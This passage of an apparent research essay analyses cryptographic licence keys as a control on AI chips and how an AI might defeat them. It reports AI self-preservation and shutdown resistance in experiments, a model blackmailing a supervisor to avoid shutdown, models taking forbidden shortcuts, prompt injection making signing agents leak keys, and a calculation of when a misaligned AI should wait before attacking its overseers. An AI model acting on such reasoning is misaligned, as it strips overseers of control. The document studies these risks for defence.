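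Successes are also harder to see than failures. A theft of $1.5 billion makes headlines, whereas *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends) calls the work of replacing the root key "largely invisible to the public". Governments keep most records of nuclear locks secret, so outsiders cannot tell how many people have tried to defeat the locks. Some failures also stay hidden. Without the State Department's alert, Storm-0558 might have kept reading the department's email for much longer.

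A perfect public record can be too short to prove much. IANA's page *DNSSEC Information* listed the 62nd root-key ceremony for August 2026. If each ceremony had a 4.7 per cent risk of misuse, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no misuse in 62 ceremonies. Officials who met weekly to approve AI licences would hold 62 meetings in 14 months.

People seldom use the two keys with the best records. The root key is used about four times a year, and missile crews have never needed to enter a launch code in war. Microsoft's servers and Ronin's validators, by contrast, signed messages constantly. Chip licensing could require billions of signatures a day, which would make it more like those two systems.

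The root zone combines frequent signing with a main key that stays locked away. At each ceremony, the officers use the main key only to approve temporary keys, which Verisign then uses to sign the directory's entries. An AI regulator could do the same by meeting every few weeks to approve a temporary key for the machine that issues licences. The chips would have to check two signatures instead of one, but a thief who stole the machine's key could use it only until the approval expired.

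## Could an AI calculate a key, steal it or get its holders to sign?

A working lock opens for anyone who has a valid signature. To get one without permission, an AI could try to calculate the private key from the public key, steal the private key, or persuade, trick or threaten its holders into signing. The calculation is infeasible with ordinary computers and published mathematics. Human thieves have stolen keys and tricked holders into signing, and AI systems are already good at some of the skills involved.

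### Calculating the private key

The private key for a 256-bit elliptic curve has about 2²⁵⁶ possible values, but an attacker doesn't have to try them all. The best known general method is to calculate points on the curve, each from a different combination of the public key and numbers the attacker has chosen, until the same point turns up twice. The attacker can then set the two combinations equal and solve for the private key. Finding a match takes roughly the square root of the number of points, which is 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ steps.

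Suppose an AI could take 10²² steps a second. It would need:

(3.4 × 10³⁸) ÷ 10²² = 3.4 × 10¹⁶ seconds

This is about 1.1 billion years. The assumed speed is generous, since ten million H100 chips together perform about 10²² simple operations a second, and each step takes hundreds of operations or more. Computers a thousand times faster would still need a million years. The AI's chance of finding a match in the first year would be about 1 in 2 × 10¹⁸.

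Greater intelligence doesn't shorten this calculation. To get the key sooner, the AI would need a different kind of computer, a better method or a mistake by the people who built the system.

### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer could find the private key using Shor's algorithm, a 1994 method that exploits a repeating pattern in the curve's arithmetic. The attacker would need only the public key, which anyone could read from a chip. Quantum computers store information in qubits, which make so many errors that one reliable "logical" qubit may require hundreds of physical qubits.

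| | Logical qubits | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break 2,048-bit RSA (2021 estimate) | 6,190 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Break 2,048-bit RSA (2025 estimate) | 1,399 | 900,000 | Under a week |
| Break a 256-bit elliptic curve (2026 estimate) | 1,200 to 1,450 | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Largest machines in 2026 | Up to 96 | About 1,200 | – |

*Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) compiles the estimates in the first three rows. The figures in the last row come from *Quantum Horizon* (2026) and are for different machines. The elliptic-curve estimate first appeared in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), which deals with the curve that Bitcoin uses. A chip lock might use another 256-bit curve, but breaking it should take similar resources.

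Researchers have cut these requirements quickly just by designing better calculations. In 2017, the best design for breaking Bitcoin's curve needed 230 billion Toffoli gates, which are among the most resource-intensive basic operations in a quantum computer. The 2026 design needs 70 to 90 million, and *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a later one that needs only 25 to 28 million. Żarski and colleagues say AI has contributed to the recent progress. Other estimates suggest the attack is much harder. One from 2022 estimated that breaking the curve within an hour would take 317 million physical qubits.

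An AI could improve these designs with an ordinary computer, but using them would require access to a quantum computer hundreds of times larger than any listed in *Quantum Horizon*. Building one would take factories, specialists and a lot of money, so an AI would struggle to do it unnoticed.

A chip designer still has to plan for quantum computers, because nobody can change a hardwired public key. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US agencies have until the end of 2031 to switch their most important systems to signatures designed to resist quantum computers. A chip made in 2030 that checks only elliptic-curve signatures would probably still be in use after that deadline.

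### New mathematics

NIST has published two general-purpose standards for post-quantum signatures, which ordinary computers can make and check. ML-DSA relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies on hash functions. NIST had not finished a third standard, FN-DSA, by the end of September 2026. Nobody has proved that any of these methods is safe from all quantum computers. Żarski and colleagues point out that estimates of the resources needed to break a method are based on the best known attack, and a better one may exist.

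AI systems have begun to find better attacks. HAWK, another lattice signature, was a candidate for a later NIST standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

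The model found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's lattice. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can use this symmetry to recover the key by solving a standard problem in a lattice with about half as many dimensions. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to regain their original strength. The Hacker News (2026) reported that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew their scheme the day after Anthropic published it.

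On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum method, found by an unreleased version of Claude, for attacking the kind of lattice problem behind ML-DSA. False rumours had already spread that an AI had broken RSA. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the new method poses no immediate threat. It beats older methods only on keys far larger than anyone uses. A panel of 21 independent cryptographers found it much slower at the standard sizes than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical.

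The panel nevertheless expects others to improve the method soon, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* quotes Anthropic as saying the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". The attack doesn't affect SLH-DSA.

None of this work weakens elliptic curves against ordinary computers. Mathematicians have studied these curves for cryptography since the 1980s, much longer than they have studied HAWK. But the HAWK attack shows that expert review can miss a serious weakness that an AI can find within days. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack before publishing it. If an AI found a way to forge chip licences and kept it secret, the key holders might not find out until they noticed licences they hadn't issued.

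The best defence is to use several methods. The panel recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics, which would suit Petrie's plan to mix several kinds of security block on one chip. The attacker would then have to forge several kinds of signature to unlock the whole chip. Petrie also suggests blocks that share a 256-bit secret with the key holder and use AES, a standard encryption method, to check licences. Even a quantum computer would need about 2¹²⁸ consecutive steps to search for such a secret.

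These alternatives have costs:

- **Size.** An elliptic-curve signature takes up 64 bytes, while the smallest in NIST's standards are 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA and 7,856 for SLH-DSA. If a million chips needed 2 billion signatures a day, as on Petrie's earlier figures, the daily total would rise from 128 gigabytes to nearly 16 terabytes with SLH-DSA.
- **Sharing.** Hash-based signatures are hard for a quorum to produce jointly, because the key holders can't simply add up partial results. If five holders each signed separately, every SLH-DSA licence would need about 39 kilobytes of signatures.
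- **Secrecy.** With AES, the key holder needs a copy of every block's secret. The secrets for a billion blocks would fill 32 gigabytes, so a thief could carry them all away on a memory stick.

### Mistakes in the signing equipment

A sound signature method can still leak its key if programmers implement it badly. Each elliptic-curve signature combines the private key with a random number, which the signer must keep secret and never reuse. Two signatures made with the same number give an outsider two equations with two unknowns, one of which is the private key. In 2010, hackers announced that Sony had made this mistake with the PlayStation 3, which let them calculate the key Sony used to approve software.

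Post-quantum signatures are vulnerable to similar mistakes. Brinkmann, Kraus and May (2026) show in *Halfspace Learning for Lattice Signature Key Recovery from Signs* that a tiny leak of the secret randomness can reveal an ML-DSA key. AI systems are also good at finding programming errors. Anthropic says that before Claude Mythos Preview attacked HAWK, it had found flaws in several major cryptographic libraries, which other software uses for encryption and signatures.

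Keeping the signing device offline makes it harder for an AI to exploit a flaw, because the AI can't send it test messages or measure how long each reply takes. The AI could still study the signatures, which have to reach the chips. An offline device is also slow to repair, since someone has to bring each update to it in person and check that the update is genuine.

### Stealing the key

How a thief would steal a key depends on where its holder keeps it:

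| | Memorised code | Key in an ordinary file | Key in a hardware security module (HSM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a thief could get it | Overhear it, or make the holder reveal it | Read the computer's files or memory | Break into the device or exploit a flaw in it |
| How a thief could use it without copying it | Trick the holder into entering it | Take over the software that signs | Send the device a false request |
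| Main drawback for the holder | Easy to forget, and people can't sign in their heads | Any program with enough access can copy it | Costs more, and needs secure backups |

The HSM is the safest of the three against copying. The danger of false requests grows when organisations let AI agents use signing keys, as programmers already do to sign software changes. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes an agent system that leaked private keys less than five minutes after an attacker sent it an email containing hidden instructions.

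Sambrook and Sovio moved the keys into a hardware keystore, such as an HSM. The agent could no longer leak a key, but it could still request a signature on the wrong document. The keystore couldn't detect whether the request came from the agent's user or from instructions an attacker had planted in something the agent had read.

Researchers tested three AI models with planted instructions to sign a different document or reveal a private key. With only basic protection, the attacks succeeded in 26 of 144 trials, or 18.1 per cent. In one group of trials, the models had to use a keystore but nothing else checked their requests, and 16 of 72 attempts to swap the document succeeded. A fourth model, which the researchers left out of the total, resisted 47 of 48 attacks without extra protection.

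With the full set of protections, none of the 144 attacks succeeded. The most effective protection was a simple hash comparison. Before the agent read anything from outside, its user computed a hash of the document to be signed and gave it to the software guarding the keystore. If the agent later submitted a different document, the hashes didn't match and the software refused the request, however cleverly the attacker had worded the planted instructions.

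It doesn't work if the user can't name the document in advance, as when an agent has to go through an inbox and sign whatever needs signing. The researchers tried using a second AI as a judge, which was given the user's instructions and the file's name but not its contents. The judge stopped every attempt to substitute appendix_b.txt for the contract.txt the user had asked for, but it blocked none of the 60 trials in which the attacker renamed the substitute contract_v2_final_approved.txt.

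Sambrook and Sovio therefore send such requests to a person. In their attack tests, nobody answered, and the system blocked each request when it timed out. The results show that the system reliably asks for human approval, but not that a busy person would notice the substitute. The researchers acknowledge that people who receive too many requests may start approving them without looking, and their prototype doesn't limit how many requests it sends.

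Most of the tests also used software that imitates an HSM, and the attacks used fixed texts, not an AI that could adapt to each failure. The study is strong evidence that a secure device needs a separate check on what it signs, but much weaker evidence that such checks would stop a capable AI.

For chip licences, officials could approve a list of chips and an expiry date before any AI agent handled the applications. The licensing machine would then reject requests for chips that weren't on the list. This would be more practical than asking an AI to judge every request. Sambrook and Sovio's judge handled about 0.8 requests a second. At that speed, it would take eight hours to process the signatures that Petrie's million chips might need in one second. An operator could run many judges in parallel, but they could all make the same mistake.

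### Limiting what a thief can do with a key

A licensing body could follow the DNS root zone's practice of keeping a main key offline and using short-lived keys for daily signing. Replacing the short-lived keys more often gives a thief less time to use a stolen one, but it requires more ceremonies and creates more opportunities for a mistake that stops every chip.

Another way to limit the damage from a stolen key is to use different keys for different batches of chips, as Petrie proposes. If a million chips were divided equally among ten keys, a thief with one key could unlock 100,000 of them, still ten times the number Petrie considers a serious breach. Reducing that to 10,000 would take 100 keys. Separate keys help only if the licensing body stores them separately, because an attacker who gained control of an HSM holding all of them could use every key.

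Hardwiring the public keys, as Petrie prefers, makes this expensive. Chips printed from the same masks, the stencils that define their circuits, share a hardwired key, so each new key requires at least one new mask. The factory could instead write the key into each chip after printing, but Petrie warns that someone might write in the wrong key, by accident or on purpose.

### Persuading the holders

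An AI that can't get the key might try to persuade the people who hold it to sign. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first experiment, people rated how much they agreed with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to increase their agreement. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. Elite competitive debaters, who had been paid to research the topics and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group. The AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary people did.

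The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as a human's. Without that limit, its replies averaged 294 words and began in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The AI also made about three times as many factual claims per conversation as it did under the limit. People were poor at telling which claims were false, and false claims persuaded them about as well as true ones.

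In another experiment, the AI competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Donating money in the study was different from surrendering a key. The participants could give away at most £1, the cause was respectable, and giving broke no rule. A key holder who signed an improper licence might lose their job or go to prison, and would probably be trained and have colleagues to consult. The participants had also agreed to talk to strangers, which a key holder can refuse to do. The study shows that AI can argue better than experts by text, but it doesn't measure whether AI can persuade someone to betray a duty.

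An AI could also argue that a risky training run was safe, so that the official signed it in good faith. This is subtler than asking for the key and closer to what the experiments measured, since the official would only have to change his mind about a disputed question.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading does little to protect a licensing body, because a signature stays valid even if the signer later changes their mind.

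Key holders could forbid private conversations with the AI under review and accept only short written applications. The experiments suggest that this would remove much of the AI's advantage, but the AI was still as persuasive as the coached debaters when its replies were short and slow. An official who reads only a short summary may also miss the detail that shows a training run is dangerous.

### Imitating someone the holder trusts

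An AI may do better by pretending to be someone the key holder already obeys. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent 101 people emails containing a link. Ordinary phishing emails got 12 per cent of recipients to click. Emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient got 54 per cent, and so did emails that an AI had researched and written by itself. The groups were small, and the AI models are now old. Clicking a link is also much easier than signing a licence. But one click might let an attacker alter what the holder sees on screen, and a false display led the signers at Bybit to approve a theft.

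Imitation voices are convincing too. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played people recordings of real voices and AI copies. Listeners thought a copy and the original came from the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A key holder might do better with a close colleague's voice, or worse on a bad line in an emergency.

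Several fake colleagues can be more persuasive than one. In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which criminals used AI to imitate the firm's finance chief and other staff. A key holder who joined a video call to check with the rest of the quorum could fall for the same trick.

The simplest defence is a rule that a call or email is never enough to authorise a signature. Before signing, the holder would contact the supposed sender through a phone number or other channel agreed in advance. This takes time, and it may fail if an attacker invents an emergency when the real colleague is hard to reach.

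Holders also need a display that doesn't depend on the computer sending the request. A signing device with its own screen could show "20,000 chips at this data centre until Friday" before the holder pressed a button. That helps only if the signed message contains those details in a form the device can read. For a model release, the screen can show only a hash. Each holder who wanted to check it independently would have to recompute it from the weights, and reading two terabytes of weights at one gigabyte a second would take 33 minutes.

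### Threatening the holders

An AI could threaten a key holder directly, or recruit people to do it. In the comments on *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, one reader says an AI might escape by, among other ways, threatening enough custodians, the power company and the owner of the server room. The proposer answers that the AI would first have to find out who the custodians were. Anonymity makes threats harder, but it also stops the public from checking whether the custodians are competent and independent. Whoever appoints them also still has a list that someone could steal.

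In *Neuroscience Meets Cryptography*, Bojinov, Sanchez and colleagues (2012) tried to create a secret that a person could use but not recite. Participants played a computer game in which they pressed keys to catch falling objects. Without telling them, the researchers had the game repeat a sequence of 30 key presses. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, the participants played that sequence better than unfamiliar ones, although they could not reconstruct it or recognise short pieces of it. Some still had this advantage two weeks later. To verify someone's identity, a computer would mix the secret sequence with others and check whether the person played it better than the rest.

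There are about 2³⁸ possible sequences, far too few for a signing key. But the game could control access to an HSM that limits the number of attempts. The computer running the game would have to store the sequence, so an AI might steal it from there. The check also takes several minutes, far longer than typing a PIN.

A bigger weakness is that a kidnapper could take the holder to the device and make him play. Bojinov and colleagues therefore intended the game for places where a guard could see that someone was under threat. But the guard might notice nothing wrong if the threat was against the holder's family. An HSM could accept a second PIN that secretly raised the alarm while seeming to work normally, but a frightened holder might not dare to use it.

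Delays protect against threats as well as tricks. If a licence took effect two days after the quorum signed it, a holder would have time to report a threat, and the others could discover that a call had been fake. The lock or the licensing machine would need a trustworthy clock to enforce the delay, and somebody would need the power to cancel the licence. If any one holder could cancel it, an attacker who controlled that person could block every renewal, but if cancelling took a quorum, the honest holders might not gather in time.

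Officials could sign routine renewals two days early with little downside. But Petrie's chips need a new licence after every blackout, so a hospital might have to wait two days to restart its AI system.

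## Would a misaligned AI attack the keys first?

An AI that could steal a key, or persuade its holders to sign, would not necessarily try. That would depend on what it wanted, what it stood to lose and whether it expected a better chance later. The case for expecting an early attack runs as follows:

1. An AI can pursue almost any goal better if it keeps running.
2. A capable AI will therefore try to keep running.
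3. Whoever controls the key can stop it.
4. The AI will therefore try to take the key or disable the lock.
5. It will try early, before anyone has a reason to withhold a signature.

The first two steps are much older than chip licensing. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain drives, including one to protect themselves from harm. By drives, he meant tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom made the more general claim, quoted in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), that some intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Staying switched on is an obvious candidate, because a system that isn't running can't prove theorems, earn money or care for patients.

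The last three steps depend on how people have set up the controls. An AI facing a stop key only has to block the stop message. An AI that took a continue key would still be easy to stop, because the developer could delete the model's weights and the data centre could cut the power. It might do better to start by attacking whichever control was weakest, or by copying itself to chips that have no lock. The argument therefore gives an AI a reason to escape human control, but it doesn't show that the AI would begin with the keys.

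### Does every goal favour staying switched on?

Thorstad, a philosopher who doubts that shutdown would be as hard as others fear, thinks that even the second step needs more support. An AI may have several goals, such as curing diseases and respecting its operators' wishes. Staying on helps with the first goal, but resisting shutdown conflicts with the second. Whether the AI resists depends on how much weight it gives to each, and Bostrom's claim doesn't settle that. Thorstad adds that a catastrophe for humanity would hinder many goals, so an AI that would resist being switched off during an ordinary task might not resist when continuing would cause a disaster. He also cites Gallow, Sharadin, and Southan and colleagues, who have recently criticized the argument.

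This objection is weaker if the AI is misaligned, since the flaw may be that it doesn't respect people's wishes. But an AI could have some unintended goals and still care about people. Thorstad compares such an AI to his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but isn't going to eat him.

Some researchers have tried to replace the informal argument with proofs. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions. The theorems suggest that such agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even at a cost to themselves. One condition is that the agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with the button, not about the interference itself. Such an agent tries to stop anyone from pressing the button if it expects a better result with the button unpressed.

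Thorstad replies that this leaves out what the agent learns when somebody asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't treat disobeying a request as the same as never receiving one. An expired licence is much less informative, because it could also result from a lost connection. If the holders wanted a well-meaning AI to take a refusal seriously, they would have to tell it that they had refused, and preferably why.

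Another proof, by Krakovna and Kramar, assumes that training makes an AI equally likely to learn any of the goals that would have earned it full marks in training. In a new situation, far more of those goals would lead the AI to stay on than to shut down. Thorstad objects that modern AI systems don't learn like this, because they carry lessons over from familiar situations to similar new ones. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one. His objection seems right about current models, but it is reassuring only if training included enough shutdown requests for the model to learn from.

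Stopping an AI can also be temporary. When a licence lapses, the weights stay in storage and the model can resume once the holders sign again. A week's pause would ruin an AI's plan to win an election on Tuesday, but it would hardly matter to an AI that could pursue its goal for centuries, unless it expected never to be restarted. An AI might also accept being switched off if another copy could continue its work.

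Developers could try to remove an AI's preference for a long life. Thorstad describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. In one example, the game lasts two moves, but the agent can add three more by stepping on a button. An ordinary agent learns to do this because the extra moves let it collect more coins. Cullen and colleagues rewarded their agents for being neutral about how long the game lasted and for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

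The method worked on small grids, but a perfectly neutral agent would still press the button half the time, because not preferring a longer game doesn't commit it to leaving the button alone. The agent would also keep choosing the short game half the time even if the long one offered a thousand more coins, and Thorstad asks whether developers should accept such losses before anyone has shown that they need to.

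### When it makes sense to let people decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot that has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a human choose between the two. It wants whatever the human wants, but it isn't sure what that is.

Suppose the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 to the human or to do 5 worth of harm:

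| The robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan | 10 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The robot does best to wait for the human's decision, because the human will stop the plan only if it is bad. The robot therefore gains from having an off switch, much as a new employee gains from asking the boss before sending a risky email.

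The result depends on the human's judgment. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 5 − 7.5e on average. At an error rate of one in three, that falls to 2.5, the same as the robot gets by acting without asking. The result also depends on how unsure the robot is about the plan. A robot that was certain the plan was good would get 10 by acting and less by asking someone who might make a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

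*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a related game and notes that the standard version gives the AI no option to defer to a person. This helps explain why theorists disagree so much about whether an AI would resist shutdown.

None of this is very reassuring about an AI that is already misaligned. Suppose the plan is worth 10 to the AI whether people like it or not, and people would approve it half the time. Acting without approval is then worth 10, and waiting for approval is worth 5 on average. The AI may be very unsure what people want, but it has no reason to ask, because it isn't trying to please them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have described a kind of AI that would be safer to build, but they haven't shown that an AI with other goals would defer to people.

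A lock helps here because the misaligned AI has to defeat it before acting. In this example, the AI would do better to ask for approval unless its chance of success was above 50 per cent.

### Why an AI might protect its key holders

An AI that needs a new signature every week to keep running has a reason to keep the signers alive and willing to help. Killing them would stop the AI when its last licence ran out. An openly hostile act could have the same effect, since the survivors would refuse to renew. On this view, a continue key restrains even an AI that cares nothing for people.

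The restraint depends on the secret being usable only by humans. If a password unlocked the chips, an AI that learned it would no longer need the person who knew it, and that person would become a threat because they could change the password. With weekly licences, the AI has to return to the holders for each new licence.

An AI that needs a new signature every week has a reason to protect the key holders, but it also has a reason to steal the private key, because it could then keep renewing its own licence. If licences last a week and chips last five years, tricking the holders into signing once would give the AI one week of running time, while stealing the key would give it about 260 weeks.

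| What the AI has obtained | How long it can keep running | What it still needs from the holders |
|---|---|---|
| A licence the holders approved | One period | Another approval |
| A licence obtained by deceit | One period | Another approval or another deception |
| A stockpile of licences | Until the stockpile runs out | Nothing until then |
| A password | Until someone changes it | That they leave it unchanged |
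| The signing key | As long as the chips accept it | Nothing |

The AI also doesn't need all the holders. Under a 5-of-9 rule, it could lose four and still get its licence, so the rule protects any one holder less than it protects the group. The AI might even benefit if a strict holder died and the government appointed a more trusting one. The incentive is worse with a stop key, because the AI doesn't need those holders for anything and they can't order a shutdown if they're dead.

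An AI that depended on people's signatures could still coerce them, because a frightened official can sign a licence as well as a willing one. It would do best with key holders who were healthy, compliant and poorly informed. Dependence on signatures therefore gives some protection against a massacre, but much less against blackmail or a long campaign of deception.

Today's AI systems also need people to run power stations, repair data centres and make new chips. That would give a far-sighted AI a reason to avoid disaster even without chip licensing. Robots might eventually do all those jobs, but they couldn't do the signing without the private key. The keys might therefore become more important as people became less necessary for everything else.

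### Waiting for a better chance

An AI could strongly want the keys and still not attack them for years. Suppose it values free action at 100, continued compliance at 40, and a failed attack at 0 because people would then shut it down. If its chance of success is p, attacking is worth 100p on average, which is better than complying only if p is above 40 per cent.

Now suppose its chance is 50 per cent today but it expects 80 per cent next year. Attacking today is worth 50 and attacking next year is worth 80, so it should wait, even though it has already passed the 40 per cent mark. Waiting has its own risk, because the developer might replace the model before then. If replacement is worth 0 to the AI, it should attack today only if it thinks there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance of being replaced, since 80 × 0.625 = 50. (This ignores whatever the AI gains by complying in the meantime,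 which makes waiting look even better.)

When a misaligned AI would attack the keys depends on whether its odds of success are rising or falling. They would rise if the AI became more capable, or if the licensing body gave AI agents more of the work of screening applications. They would also rise as chips with hardwired public keys aged. They would fall if the holders refreshed their shares and repaired the locks. Frequent model replacement would give the AI less time to prepare, but also a reason to act before it is replaced.

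The people in charge can change the other numbers too. If compliance were worth 70 to the AI instead of 40, the AI would do better to attack immediately only if its chance of success were above 70 per cent. They might raise the value of compliance by giving a cooperative AI some of what it wants, provided that they can find out what that is and it is harmless.

They also need to notice failed attacks. The calculation above assumes that the AI loses everything if it fails, but it may lose nothing if nobody detects the attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, an AI that could try ten times unnoticed would have a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Microsoft's failure to spot forged tokens in 2023 shows that undetected attacks are a real possibility.

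If a misaligned AI would wait before attacking, good behaviour is only weak evidence that an AI is aligned. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI is misaligned. If a misaligned AI would have an 80 per cent chance of attacking in its first year, a peaceful year should reduce their estimate to about 2 per cent. If that chance were only 5 per cent, because the AI prefers to wait, their estimate should fall only to about 9.5 per cent. The officials would learn more from occasions when the AI thought it could take the key safely and didn't.

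To wait successfully, an AI would have to understand its situation and hide its aims from people. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of these and other abilities and tendencies. It rated the evidence for both strategic deception and self-preservation "weakly plausible". The evidence for situational awareness, an AI's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, leaned slightly towards implausible, partly because tests cannot easily separate self-knowledge from memorised facts.

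These ratings describe the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. Uuk and colleagues covered systems available up to mid-2025 and found no study whose results they could confidently extend from the test setting to real use. They think it may be impossible to responsibly get results that do extend to real use for the most dangerous behaviour, because a fully realistic test would itself be dangerous.

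### Shutdown experiments

The best-known tests of whether AI systems resist shutdown come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. As Thorstad describes them, Schlatter and colleagues had thirteen models solve maths problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, the model was told that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

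At that stage, the models had a task to finish and nobody had told them to accept the shutdown. When the researchers told them to allow it, GPT-5's rate fell to 0 and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4's was still 72 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only after they told Grok 4 that the shutdown instruction took priority over every other instruction.

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the company's researchers blamed confusing instructions. They built a similar test and ran it 1,000 times in each of several versions, mainly on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro:

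| What the researchers told the model | How often it complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown might come, and it must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown came before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model would replace it | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure overstates Gemini's resistance because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to save work or submit answers early. With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini didn't resist either, in 500 runs each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths.

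Google DeepMind concluded that the models were trying to complete the task and were unsure which instruction mattered more. The test was too sensitive to wording to reveal a separate wish to survive, though a mild one might exist. Gemini also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle, including in 89 per cent of the cases where it had been warned about the shutdown in advance and still failed to comply.

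In the comments on the post, one reader argued that this missed the point, because a model that blocks its shutdown to finish some maths is already following the first two steps of the argument, and for now it just gives more weight to explicit instructions. One of the researchers distinguished blocking shutdown to finish a task from a general tendency to preserve itself whatever the task, and thought the narrower explanation was enough to explain the results.

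The narrower explanation is enough to worry key holders, because an AI with a long task could treat an expiring licence as an obstacle even if it had no goal of surviving beyond the task. Clear instructions seem to prevent this in models inclined to follow instructions. They are much less reassuring about a misaligned AI, which might understand that the lock takes priority and attack it anyway.

Another experiment comes closer to an attack on a key holder. Thorstad describes how Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 a set of fictional emails, which revealed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. It put pressure on the person who could stop it, much as a misaligned AI might pressure an official with a signing key. But the researchers had supplied the blackmail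 material, and the model may have been acting out a role suggested by the story.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to make their tests more like ordinary office work. They gave ten models seven computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In most versions, the rules prohibited the shortcut. In one task, a model had to finish some analysis before its computer was due to be switched off, and it could ask for an extension or tamper with the shutdown controls. Other shortcuts, such as taking cloud-computing credits from another team, had nothing to do with shutdown.

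The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 trials, or 5.1 per cent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those cases. The rate rose most, by 15.7 percentage points, when the researchers made the official procedure impossible to complete. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

A licensing system creates the same situation when it matters most, which is when the holders refuse a licence and the AI can continue only by breaking the rules. While they keep approving licences, the AI has an honest way to continue, so a record without incidents during that time is a poor guide to what it would do after its first refusal. A licensing body should test that case separately. The tasks in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' benchmark were short and had low stakes, so the 15.7-point increase does not predict what would happen after a real refusal.

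An AI trying to avoid shutdown may also simply argue against it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to treat their own operation as worth preserving. In one conversation, a model acted as a university help-desk assistant while the university was moving its accounts to another system. A judge scored it 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because it clearly argued for staying in service, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. Models trained this way cite the unfinished work and accumulated knowledge that a shutdown would waste. Key holders would probably hear such arguments often, and some would be true.

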